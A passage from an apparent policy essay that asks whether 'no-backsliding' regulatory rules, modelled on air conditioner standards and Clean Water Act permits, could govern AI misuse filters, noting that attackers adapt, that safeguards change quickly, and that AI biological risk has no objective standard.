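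This procedure would only partly work for misuse filters. A regulator could take a filter that barely met last year's limit of 4% and run it against this year's attacks. If it now missed 12% of harmful requests, the translated limit would be 12%. That would be fair to developers, who would face the same technical challenge, but three times as many harmful requests would get through. Air conditioner standards don't have this problem because air conditioners don't face attackers who adapt.

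AI safeguards also change faster than the products and permits covered by earlier no-backsliding rules. Manufacturers had five years between the air conditioner standard's publication and its effective date, and factories negotiate permits that last for years. Anthropic published its original misuse filter in early 2025 and its successor about a year later. The air conditioner case took about three years from publication to ruling. If a dispute over an AI safeguard took as long, both filters might be obsolete before a court decided which was better. Unless the developer had to wait for a quick preliminary decision before making the disputed change, the ruling would come too late to matter.

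Section 402(o) also forbids loosening a permit so far that it would violate water quality standards. States, rather than polluters, set these standards, subject to the EPA's approval, and officials can calculate whether a looser permit would meet them. No comparable standard exists for the risk that an AI system will help someone commit a biological attack. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.
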